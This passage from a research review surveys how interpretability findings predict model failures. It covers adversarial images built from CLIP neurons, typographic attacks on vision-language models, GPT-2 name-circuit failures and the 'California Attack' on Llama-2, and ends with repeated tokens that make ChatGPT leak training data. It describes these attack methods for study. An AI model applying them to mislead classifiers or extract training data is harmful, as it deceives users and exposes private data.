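Each t is the text encoder's output for a word, and each γ is that word's weight, which can be negative. With 128 descriptions per neuron, the approximation nearly restored CLIP's original accuracy. The top words for neuron 2914 are "motorhome," "yacht," "cirrus" and "cabriolet," and the images on which it has the largest effect include both cars and boats. The attack requires a neuron that covers two unrelated things, because one can then serve as false evidence for the other.

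The researchers illustrate the procedure with a picture of a cat that CLIP should classify as a dog. They start with the direction in the shared space that leads from one class to the other:

v = text("dog") − text("cat")

Next, they select the neurons whose directions line up best with v, whether they point toward "dog" or away from it. They give every word a score by adding up its weights in these neurons, each multiplied by the neuron's importance for the choice between cat and dog:

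score(word) = Σ γ(word, neuron) × (v · r)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one neuron pushes toward "dog" with a strength of 0.5 and has a weight of 0.2 for "elephant." A second neuron pushes toward "cat," so its strength is −0.3, and its weight for "elephant" is −0.1. Multiplying each strength by its weight and adding the products gives "elephant" a score of 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. Both products are positive, so "elephant" is evidence for a dog through both neurons. In the researchers' illustration, "elephant" is also one of the words tied to "dog."

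After filtering out synonyms of the wrong class, the researchers give the highest-scoring words to a language model, Llama 3, and prompt it for short image descriptions that include a cat and as many of the listed things as possible, but no dog. An image generator then makes pictures from the descriptions. One resulting picture contains a cat and an elephant, and CLIP classifies it as "dog" when the options are "cat" and "dog." The researchers also compute heat maps for pictures like this to show which regions contributed to the wrong answer. The added objects contributed the most and the true subject the least.

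To measure success, they tested five other pairs of classes, using 100 neurons and the top 25 words for each pair. They generated 100 images per pair, repeated the process three times, and removed by hand any image that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one. They compared the method with three baselines. The first used random neurons, the second described neurons by their indirect effects (the change in the output when a neuron is ablated), and the third used no neurons, only the words that CLIP's text encoder places closest to v. The figures are the average number of images out of 100 that CLIP misclassified.

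| True class → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The second-order method did best on every pair. Across the five pairs, about 10 in 100 of its images fooled CLIP, compared with about 2 for the similar words and fewer than 1 for random neurons. Some of the gaps are uncertain. For birds and frogs, the standard deviation across the three runs was 4.5, more than the method's lead over the similar words.

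Knowing the neurons clearly raised the error rate, but CLIP still labeled about 90 percent of the designed images correctly, so the best prediction for any one image is still a correct answer. The task was also easier than Carter and colleagues' task, because CLIP had only two labels to choose from. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest several reasons for the method's failures. A picture that excites one neuron may also excite another that cancels its effect, and the method ignores these interactions. The language model may also leave out important words, and the image generator may leave out objects.

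### Neurons or common sense?

A person who had never looked inside a network could have thought of some of these inputs, since noodles go with woks and trash goes in a waste container. They would be much less likely to guess that a baseball suggests a shark, an igloo suggests a clean room, or an elephant suggests a dog. The noodles were the most obvious of the three atlas examples and also the least effective.

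The similar-words baseline is the closest any of these studies came to testing this. It shows that the associations in CLIP's text encoder are not enough to match the second-order method, but it doesn't test a person's associations. None of the three baselines used lists of objects from people or a language model. A stricter test would be to ask either one for objects that might make a ship look like a truck, then generate images from their lists in the same way.

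Black-box search is a stronger baseline than common sense. A researcher could paste one object from each ImageNet class into a few hundred whale photographs and see which of them produced "great white shark." This search would run quickly and would probably find the baseball. Later tools such as SNAFUE, which picks natural image patches by comparing their activations, have automated much of the search while still using the network's internals. Unlike a list of successful patches, the atlas also provided an explanation, that stitching and teeth share a detector, which implies that other objects with red stitching should work too.

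That explanation could still be wrong, since the baseball might have fooled the network through another detector that nobody noticed. To check, a researcher can ablate the suspected component and see whether the picture still fools the network. Researchers have now done this for typographic attacks.

### The attention heads behind typographic errors

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, trained probes on the class token at each layer of several CLIP models, using photographs with a wrong label printed on them. Information about the object builds up gradually across the layers. Information about the printed word is scarce in the early layers and rises sharply in the second half of the network, after a few attention heads that attend mainly to the parts of the image that contain text. The head that responded most to text in one model also responded to some photographs that were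 supposed to have none, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in them.

Hufe and colleagues then ablated the text heads, which made up at most about 10 percent of all heads. Accuracy on photographs with printed labels rose by as much as 22 points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one. They had selected the heads using text added by computer, but the ablation also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photographs of real objects with real labels, so the same heads account for much of the effect there too. The researchers also warn that someone could design images to draw more attention from these heads, which should make an attack stronger, but they did not test this.

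In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues found the text heads without using class labels. They broke each head's output into features and looked at the images that activate each one. Images that activate an object feature, such as one for Siamese cats, resemble one another, while those that activate a text feature may have nothing in common except similar writing. Diverting the text heads' attention from the image raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 45.6 to as much as 82.4 percent on one set of attacks, and from 55.1 to 70.8 percent on another. Hufe and colleagues' method reached 63.7 and 66.1 percent on the same sets. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by at most about one point.

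CLIP has other odd associations besides those with written labels. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and Berend (2025) report hundreds of surprising components in several CLIP models, including some linked to words with two meanings or to compound nouns. Each component could suggest a new image to design.

### Newer vision models

Many current models answer questions about images in full sentences instead of choosing from a list of labels, and writing in an image can mislead them too. *SCAM* (2025) introduced photographs of objects next to handwritten words, with matching photographs without the words and versions with the words added by computer. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper about attacks on household robots, the SCAM tests covered 99 vision-language models, and accuracy fell by an average of 26 percent.

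In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) measured a similar effect in two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B. On 600 questions about images, misleading text reduced average accuracy from 88.9 to 57.1 percent. They also tested a defense on both of these models, as well as on InternVL3.5-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. All four models are small and at least a year old, so the results don't establish how often the strongest models of late 2026 make such errors.

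Lu and colleagues also changed the misleading text to find out why it works. Blurring, rotating or shrinking it, or changing its font or contrast, raised accuracy only to 64.6 percent. Changing or removing its meaning, for example by substituting a vaguer word or meaningless characters, raised accuracy to 86.6 percent. We would expect this if these models, like CLIP's multimodal neurons, respond more to a word's meaning than to its appearance, although the second group of changes included deleting the text altogether.

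In a further test with 1,810 questions, they replaced the misleading text with other readable words. Words unrelated to the question did little harm, whether or not they fitted the image, while words relevant to the question that did not fit the image did more. A researcher therefore has to know both the question and the image to predict whether a written label will mislead one of these models.

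## Prompts that should defeat a name-prediction circuit in GPT-2

The designed images relied on what researchers knew about a few neurons or features. A circuit that runs from input to output should allow fuller predictions, because researchers can follow a new input through every step. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found such a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The circuit detects which of two names has appeared twice and predicts the other, so it should fail when both names have appeared twice. On such prompts, GPT-2 small made many more mistakes than usual but still chose the right name most of the time.

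### Choosing between two names

The unfinished sentence "After Mary and John arrived at the café, John gave a drink to" naturally continues with "Mary." Mary is the indirect object because she receives the drink, so researchers call the task of predicting her name indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 templates, using 100 first names, short lists of places and objects, and both orders of the names.

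A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The main measure in these experiments is

logit difference = logit of the recipient − logit of the giver

If these were the only two possible tokens, a logit difference of d would give the recipient a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 0 therefore means 50 percent, and a difference of 2 means 88 percent. Over 100,000 ordinary prompts, GPT-2's average difference was 3.56, and it ranked the recipient above the giver 99.3 percent of the time. The recipient's actual probability averaged only 49 percent, because GPT-2 also gives some probability to other words, such as "the" and "her."

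### Twenty-six attention heads

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backward. They used a form of patching that replaces what one head sends to another along a single route, with the new value coming from a prompt that has three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route mattered. They found the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on back to the names in the prompt. The resulting circuit contains 26 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, and they summarize it as an algorithm with three steps:

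1. List the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The table shows what each type of head does in the example. Each label gives the layer and then the head within it, both counted from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John," attend to the first "John" and record where it is |
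| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the first "John" to the position of the word after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John," attend to the word after the first "John," which also reveals the repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
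| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names when the main name movers are missing, in most cases |

The previous token heads and induction heads are the same kinds that continue the sequence A B C A B with C, but here the induction heads' output mainly marks that John has appeared before and where.

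The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its earlier position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from prompts with different names or with the names in the opposite order. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is +1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. "Name" is +1 for the correct name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name in the prompt. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so GPT-2 preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary.

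When the researchers replaced all the other heads with their average activations, the 26 heads retained 87 percent of the logit difference. They left the layers of neurons between the attention layers in place and did not explain what these contribute. The account has other gaps. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent because other heads took over. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

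### Repeating both names

Räuker and colleagues had argued that researchers should test an interpretation by doing something useful with it, so Wang and colleagues designed prompts to confuse GPT-2. Suppose we add the sentence "Mary had a good day" just before John gives the drink. The names are now Mary, John, Mary, John. The second step of the algorithm removes every name that appears more than once, which leaves nothing to output.

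Following the prompt through the heads gives the same result. The duplicate token heads now mark both the second "Mary" and the second "John" as repeats. At the last word, the S-inhibition heads can attend to either. If they attend equally to both, they steer the name movers away from both names, and neither name has an advantage. The logit difference should then be close to zero, and GPT-2 should rank the giver higher about half the time.

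Wang and colleagues tested five added sentences, such as "Mary was tired." As a control, they added the same sentences about John, the giver. John then appears three times and Mary once, so the algorithm still outputs Mary.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the recipient | Giver ranked above recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
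| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Repeating the recipient's name made errors more than 30 times as common, and the control shows that the added sentence alone was not responsible. But the error rate was 23.4 percent, well below the 50 percent that a strict reading of the algorithm implies.

The researchers concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. A person who had never looked inside GPT-2 might guess that it predicts whichever name has appeared less often. That rule gives the recipient on ordinary prompts and in the control, and a tie when both names appear twice. The error rates therefore fit this simple counting rule as well as they fit the circuit.

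The S-inhibition heads provide better evidence, because they attended to the second mentions of both the giver and the recipient, as the derivation above requires. But Wang and colleagues had never studied prompts with this pattern, and they acknowledge that they don't fully understand what the circuit does with them.

### DoubleIO and TripleIO

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran similar prompts through both the full model and the isolated circuit. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object (IO) twice, by adding a short clause such as "Mary was happy." Their TripleIO prompts also add a sentence such as "Mary sat on a bench." They assumed the circuit suppresses the most frequent name, so they expected it to choose the giver on TripleIO. The original algorithm instead removes every repeated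 name, however often it appears, which leaves no name to predict for either kind of prompt.

The researchers tested 200 prompts of each kind. The two-way probabilities below come from applying the earlier formula to the model's average logit difference.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Model's two-way probability | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.484 | 97.0% | 3.119 | 0.895 |
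| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 89.3% | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 77.3% | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Nainani and colleagues report that GPT-2 prefers the right name about 89 percent of the time on DoubleIO. That figure matches the average logit difference converted to a probability, so it is probably not the share of prompts GPT-2 got right. The 23.4 percent error rate was a count of wrong answers, so the logit differences are easier to compare than the percentages. Wang and colleagues' prompts reduced the average difference to 1.23, much lower than the 2.118 on DoubleIO, although both sets mention each name exactly twice. The wording must matter too, and the three-step algorithm doesn't account for it.

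The original prediction was right about the direction of the effect, since each extra mention of the recipient weakened GPT-2's preference for it. But the model did not fail completely, and it still favored the recipient on average even on TripleIO.

The isolated circuit did surprisingly well, scoring almost as high on DoubleIO as on ordinary prompts and slightly higher on TripleIO. Anyone using it as a stand-in for GPT-2 would have predicted that these prompts would have almost no effect, rather than the complete confusion predicted by the written algorithm.

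### S2 Hacking

The circuit's success was a by-product of how researchers isolate circuits. They keep the chosen routes through the network and replace the activations along all other routes with averages. On ordinary prompts, John is the only repeated name, so the only important route into the duplicate token heads starts at the second "John." The published circuit includes that route and omits the corresponding routes from other words.

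On a DoubleIO prompt, the ablation that isolates the circuit therefore erases the information that Mary has appeared twice, which would otherwise interfere with the prediction. The duplicate token heads detect only John's repeat, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from John, and the name movers copy "Mary," the right answer.

Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking because S2 is the label for the second mention of the subject (John). They traced it by comparing where heads attend in the full model and in the isolated circuit. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second mentions of both names in the full model, but more than twice as much to John's in the isolated circuit. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same direction. None of this is visible on ordinary prompts, which have no second repeated name to erase.

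### How GPT-2 handles two repeated names

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original search on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, with no important new ones. The DoubleIO circuit needed 10 extra connections from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which raised the total from 110 to 120. The TripleIO circuit needed another 10 from the third "Mary." With these connections, each circuit reproduced a little under 80 percent of the full model's logit difference. Adding connections from the first "Mary" instead had little effect.

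GPT-2 can use the same heads to suppress either name. The original circuit was incomplete because the prompts used to find it never repeated the recipient. The full model still tends to answer DoubleIO prompts correctly because S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John", possibly because John is always the most recent name. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the distance between the repeated names and the end of the prompt.

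GPT-2 also does better on DoubleIO when the recipient is named first. Nainani and colleagues attribute this partly to previous token head 2.2, which responds mainly to the first name in the prompt, but they did not work out how the whole circuit chooses between two repeated names.

Name order affects the mechanism on ordinary prompts as well. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They divided a head's attention score for two positions into a sum of parts:

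score = Σ (x·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·y)

Here x is the activation at the position where the head is working, and y is the activation at the position it might attend to. Each pair uₖ and vₖ consists of two directions derived from the head's weights, and σₖ is the strength of that pair. Because x and y are sums of the outputs of earlier components, the researchers could find which component contributed to each part. They removed the largest contributions until the head no longer attended to that position, then repeated the process for the heads that made those contributions.

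In GPT-2, the resulting circuits fell into distinct groups depending on the order of the names, and the same heads received different information in each group. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the circuits depended more on the exact wording. Predicting the response to a new prompt may therefore require knowing what information reaches the heads as well as which heads take part. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe this information in words. For GPT-2 small, 63 percent of the descriptions passed a statistical test, compared with 31 percent for the larger Gemma-2 2B.

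### Searching for a circuit's worst cases

DoubleIO exposed a weakness of the circuit on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that three published circuits can also fail on the kind of prompt researchers used to find them. The first is the name-prediction circuit. The second, the greater-than circuit, is also in GPT-2 small and completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third, the docstring circuit, is in a four-layer transformer and predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function.

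For each circuit, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others to make a million pairs. They ran the circuit on one prompt and filled in everything outside it with activations from the other. They then compared the circuit's output with the full model's output using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

divergence = Σ M(t) × ln(M(t) / C(t))

M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit assign to token t. The divergence is zero when these probabilities are equal for every token.

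| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name prediction | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

This test is harsher than comparing the logits of two names, because it covers every possible token and the paired prompts could differ in their places and objects as well as their names. Even so, the circuit failed seriously in the worst cases. In one, Sean gives a basketball, and the full model correctly predicts "Tiffany," while the circuit's top prediction is "them." That word would fit the other prompt in the pair, where Daniel gives a drink and two other people could receive it, so important information was probably coming from outside the circuit.

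The researchers noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that romantic objects may activate parts of GPT-2 that are otherwise dormant. They report further evidence for this, but the ten worst cases are ambiguous. Four involve a basketball, and in all ten a man gives something to a woman while the other prompt contains only men's names, so gender may also play a part. Prompts that varied the objects and the names separately would help distinguish these explanations.

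Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same second prompt, which had "file" among its parameters. The circuit often predicted "file" even though the word did not appear in the prompt it was supposed to complete.

The worst cases for the greater-than circuit could be predicted from the task and the way the test measures error, without any knowledge of the attention heads. A dispute that began in 1694 can end in only five later years of that century, while one that began in 1601 can end in 98. Suppose the model sees the 1694 prompt and gives equal probability to every valid year, while the circuit does the same for the 1601 prompt. The divergence is then ln(98/5), or about 3.0. If the model's prompt says 1650 instead, 49 endings are valid and the divergence is only ln(98/49), or about 0.7. The ten worst cases did combine very late years with very early ones, and in all ten the circuit's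 top answer still matched the model's.

### Different circuits for the same behavior

Researchers can also find different circuits for the same behavior, and the differences don't always matter. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It uses the operation ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The network combines six components:

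x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₂) = x₂

The component x₂ alone gives the right output for every input. The components x₁ and (x₁ ⊕ x₂) together also do, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. These two circuits share no components, but no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same five-word sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers divided the words into four groups by how common they were in the training data, and added a mixed group as a control. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each model and group, producing 75 circuits.

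The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and had different connections. But each circuit also worked well on other groups of words. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization." To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. The circuits they found in these networks differed in both structure and function.

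They also found that a common way of testing circuits can overstate a circuit's accuracy. If researchers keep every outgoing connection from the chosen components, instead of only the selected ones, the measured accuracy can rise by as much as 85 percentage points.

These results suggest caution about the 10 extra connections in the DoubleIO circuit, since extra connections don't prove that there is a new mechanism. The better evidence is that restoring the connections from the second "Mary" brought the isolated circuit closer to GPT-2, while restoring others did not.

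Hadad and colleagues want circuits with mathematical guarantees. They require the circuit's output to stay within a chosen distance δ of the network's output for every input z in a region Z:

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

To check this, they feed the same input to the full network and a copy of the circuit, and use a program called a verifier to calculate the largest possible difference between the outputs. In experiments on image networks, circuits found by testing individual samples stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to an image. The new method prevents this within the chosen region, such as all small changes to a set of known images. A prompt with an additional sentence would be outside such a region, so the guarantee would not cover a test like DoubleIO.

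### Reading failures from sparse features

Other researchers have used the name task to forecast which prompts a model will get right, and GPT-2's failures can also be used to start looking for a mechanism. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts and looked for features that were more active when it failed, using a sparse autoencoder that breaks the activations at layer 8 into 24,576 features. GPT-2 got 79.7 percent of the prompts right. This is lower than Wang and colleagues' 99.3 percent, partly because the scoring was stricter. The next word had to be the recipient's name, so "the" counted as a failure.

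The feature most strongly linked to failure was labeled as relating to cryptographic keys. It was active almost exclusively on prompts in which someone gives "the keys." GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3 percent), compared with 7.5 percent of the others. The word "keys" might activate an idea about encryption, which then interferes with the choice of name.

The researchers checked this explanation in three ways, and it did poorly each time. Ablating the feature should have raised accuracy on the keys prompts, but accuracy fell slightly, from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. They also trained a simple classifier to predict failure and measured how often it rated a random failed prompt as riskier than a random successful one. It scored 0.929 using the raw activations and 0.927 using the 100 most relevant features, so the features did not improve the prediction. Finally, they generated five sets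 of prompts and found that the keys prompts failed 75 to 93.3 percent of the time in every set, but the cryptography feature was the top feature in only one.

The prediction that GPT-2 will usually fail on prompts about keys was therefore reliable, even though the proposed mechanism was probably wrong. The failures may instead occur because "the keys to" often continues with "the," as in "the keys to the house," which would count as an error here. The name-prediction circuit explains which of two names GPT-2 rates as more likely, but not whether it will output a name at all.

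### When rewording changes the features

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses the term "interpretable replacement networks" for simpler networks that approximate part of a language model using features people can label. Sparse autoencoders are one type, and transcoders, which approximate the output of a layer of neurons, are another. To predict the response to a new prompt from such features, a researcher has to assume that the approximation still holds for that prompt.

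Ladner and Althoff tested how much the active features change when a text is reworded, using five small language models. They listed the 20 most active features before and after each change, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym gave an average score of 0.37, so about 11 of the 20 features stayed on the list. Rephrasing the sentence reduced the score to 0.13, or about five features. GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable, keeping about 18 features after a synonym and 14 after a rephrasing.

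Such tests can find bad cases but can't rule out worse ones. Ladner and Althoff therefore defined a region of activations around each sentence that covers its rewordings, and used a verifier to calculate the largest error the replacement network could make anywhere in the region:

|layer(h) − replacement(h)| ≤ δ for every h in the region

The bound applies to each number in the layer's output. In GPT-2, the error bounds grew in later layers. Loose bounds were not the only reason, since the errors the researchers could actually produce also grew. Training a sparse autoencoder to account for the verifier's bounds reduced the maximum possible error by about 90 percent. Even so, the researchers could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay on the list after any rewording in the region.

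Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its top next-word prediction 21 percent of the time, and an accurate explanation should change when the model's computation does. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, so they do not yet bound how much error might build up across the whole model.

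## Prompts aimed at known attention heads and features in larger language models

The name-prediction circuit is in a model with 124 million parameters, while the smallest version of Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, has 7 billion. Researchers have explained only parts of what models of this size do, such as the role of a few heads or the likely meaning of a feature. They can still use these partial explanations to design prompts, and some of the predictions based on them have been correct.

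### Forbidding the right answer

*Forbidden Facts* (2023) studied how Llama-2 handles conflicting demands. The user asks it to complete a fact, such as the name of the state that contains the Golden Gate Bridge, while the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) forbids one word. Llama-2 can't both obey and answer correctly if that word is "California," but it can if the word is a different one. The study used only facts that Llama-2 knew. On average, forbidding the correct answer lowered the odds of that answer by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding an incorrect one.

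To find the cause, they worked backward from the output. At the last position in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model adds up 1,057 terms: the token's initial representation and the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and 32 layers of neurons.

probabilities = softmax(U · norm(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₅₇))

Each r is one component's output. The function "norm" rescales the sum, U converts it into logits, and softmax turns those into probabilities. Suppression can affect the answer only through these outputs, whatever happens earlier in the model. The researchers used patching to measure how much each component lowered the odds of the forbidden word, and found that 35 of them (28 heads and 7 layers of neurons) could account for the average effect. The number was 41 in an earlier abstract of the paper. Some other components worked against the instruction by making the forbidden word more likely.

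The 28 heads attended to different things and processed that information differently. The researchers concentrated on the strongest ones but could not fully explain any single head.

### The California Attack

Some of these heads lower the score of any word they attend to, and they sometimes attend to the wrong word. One head attended to "California" even when the system prompt forbade a different word. This suggests that the model can be made to fail when the correct answer is "California" by using a system prompt that forbids an unrelated word but also mentions California. The head should attend to that mention and suppress the correct answer.

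The researchers added the words "from California" to the system prompt, and Llama-2 stopped giving the right answer. They then patched one attention head without removing the added words. The odds and log-odds in this table were calculated from the reported probabilities, where log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Prompt | Probability of "California" | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 26 to 1 | 3.26 |
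| With "from California" | 17.7% | 0.22 to 1 | −1.54 |
| With "from California," one head patched | 37.3% | 0.59 to 1 | −0.52 |

The two words cut the odds by a factor of about 120. Patching the head made "California" the top answer again, which is good evidence that the head contributes to the error. But it recovered only about a fifth of the lost log-odds (1.02 of 4.80), so most of the effect must come from elsewhere.

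The researchers predicted which answer would become less likely, but not which would replace it. On their own machines the new answer was "San Francisco," while on a hosted copy of the same model it was "Bay." Their best guess was that the second most likely answer takes over. They built similar prompts for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 but found none for the 70-billion version, although they did not search hard. The largest model has 34 suppressing components, almost the same number as the smallest.

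Someone who knew nothing about the heads might also have guessed that mentioning California near a prohibition would confuse the model. A useful control would be to add "from Texas" instead. If the explanation is right, this should interfere much less with the answer "California" and more with questions whose answer is "Texas."

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small also suppress the tokens they attend to. Inserted characters can distract the heads that Claude uses to track the length of a line, so distraction isn't limited to suppressing heads.

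### Does the attack count as understanding?

The researchers suggested that word suppression in Llama-2 may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it without running the whole model. They reasoned that a faithful explanation would have to cover every quirk like the California Attack, and that no simple explanation could do so.

In an online discussion of the work, one reader argued that the attack showed the opposite, because the researchers had studied where the heads attend, used this to design a prompt, and correctly predicted its effect. Although the heads follow a faulty rule, knowing that rule is a kind of understanding.

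The researchers agreed that their analysis had led them to the attack, but clarified that they had found the distracting words by exhaustively searching for the inputs the heads attend to most, rather than by noticing that the heads favor correct answers. They also distinguished between predicting some of a model's behavior and always predicting its most likely next word. The attack works on some prompts and fails on others, and they doubted that the rule for predicting which would fit in a 100-page paper.

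Adversarial examples are weak evidence for irreducibility, because a simple mechanism can also make errors. The endpoint network from the toy example makes many, yet a single subtraction describes it completely. The better evidence for the pessimistic view is that considerable effort has failed to explain even one head, and that the patched head accounts for only a fifth of the effect. The reader's point still holds, because a correct prediction doesn't require a complete explanation. But without a complete explanation, nobody could have said in advance how often such prompts would work.

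### Telling a model not to mention something

Later experiments with similar instructions also found components with opposing effects. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told nine open models not to mention a word, inserted up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. In most of the models, the word was more likely shortly after the instruction than after the longest insertions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such difference.

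They then disabled attention heads one at a time. About 30 percent of the heads suppressed the forbidden word, 27 percent made it more likely, and the rest had little effect. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads produced at least 80 percent of the increase. The strongest suppressors were in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers in layers 12 to 17.

Mann and colleagues compare this to the human difficulty of not thinking about a white bear. But forbidding a word also mentions it, and a recent mention alone can make a word more likely. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of the instruction from that of the mention by comparing prompts that mention a concept, prompts that tell the model to suppress it, and prompts that leave it out. The concept was easiest to recover from the model's activations after a plain mention,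 somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. The instruction seems to weaken the effect of the mention without canceling it.

### Attention sinks

In another failure, a model that has to repeat one word many times drifts into unrelated text. The explanation involves attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention without carrying much information. The sink is usually the first token.

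A head assigns attention to each available token j according to its score s:

weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₘ)

A head's attention weights over the current token and all earlier ones always add up to one, so the head can't attend to nothing, even if no token is relevant. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that models therefore send the spare attention to the first token, which they represent so that it has little influence on the result. Others think models use this attention sink to store information for later.

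Models depend on their attention sinks. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), researchers discovered these sinks while trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. The models became far worse at predicting text once the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of those tokens permanently in memory fixed the problem.

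In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-2 creates an attention sink. Many heads in the first attention layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. At the first token, these heads can attend only to the token itself, so their output there is distinctive. A neuron in the next layer responds to this output by adding very large values to the token's activations, and later heads tend to attend to tokens with large activations. When the researchers ablated the responsible neurons, the large activations shrank. They found similar neurons in Llama-1, Llama-3 and Mistral.

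The first layer therefore identifies the start of a text indirectly, by detecting a token that can attend only to itself or to identical tokens. In ordinary writing, this is nearly always the first token.

### Why repetition resembles the start of a text

A long run of one word can produce nearly the same signal. In the first layer, a head takes the same information from every copy of a word. Suppose that k other tokens come before n copies of the word, and that a head spreads its attention evenly. The other tokens then contribute

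k / (k + n)

of the output. With 10 other tokens and 10 copies, they contribute half. With 990 copies, they contribute only 1 percent, and the output is almost what the head would produce if the word stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the two become indistinguishable as n grows, for a broad class of transformers that includes the ones they studied.

In practice the models needed between several hundred and several thousand repetitions. The number may be so high because heads that prefer different tokens would give the earlier text more than an even share of attention. After enough repetitions, the neurons that normally respond to the first token also respond to the repeated ones, which creates many false sinks. Ablating those neurons shrank the activations of the repeated tokens as well.

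Up to this point, the mechanism explained a known failure. In 2023, other researchers had reported that repetition could disrupt ChatGPT's output and sometimes make it reproduce its training data.

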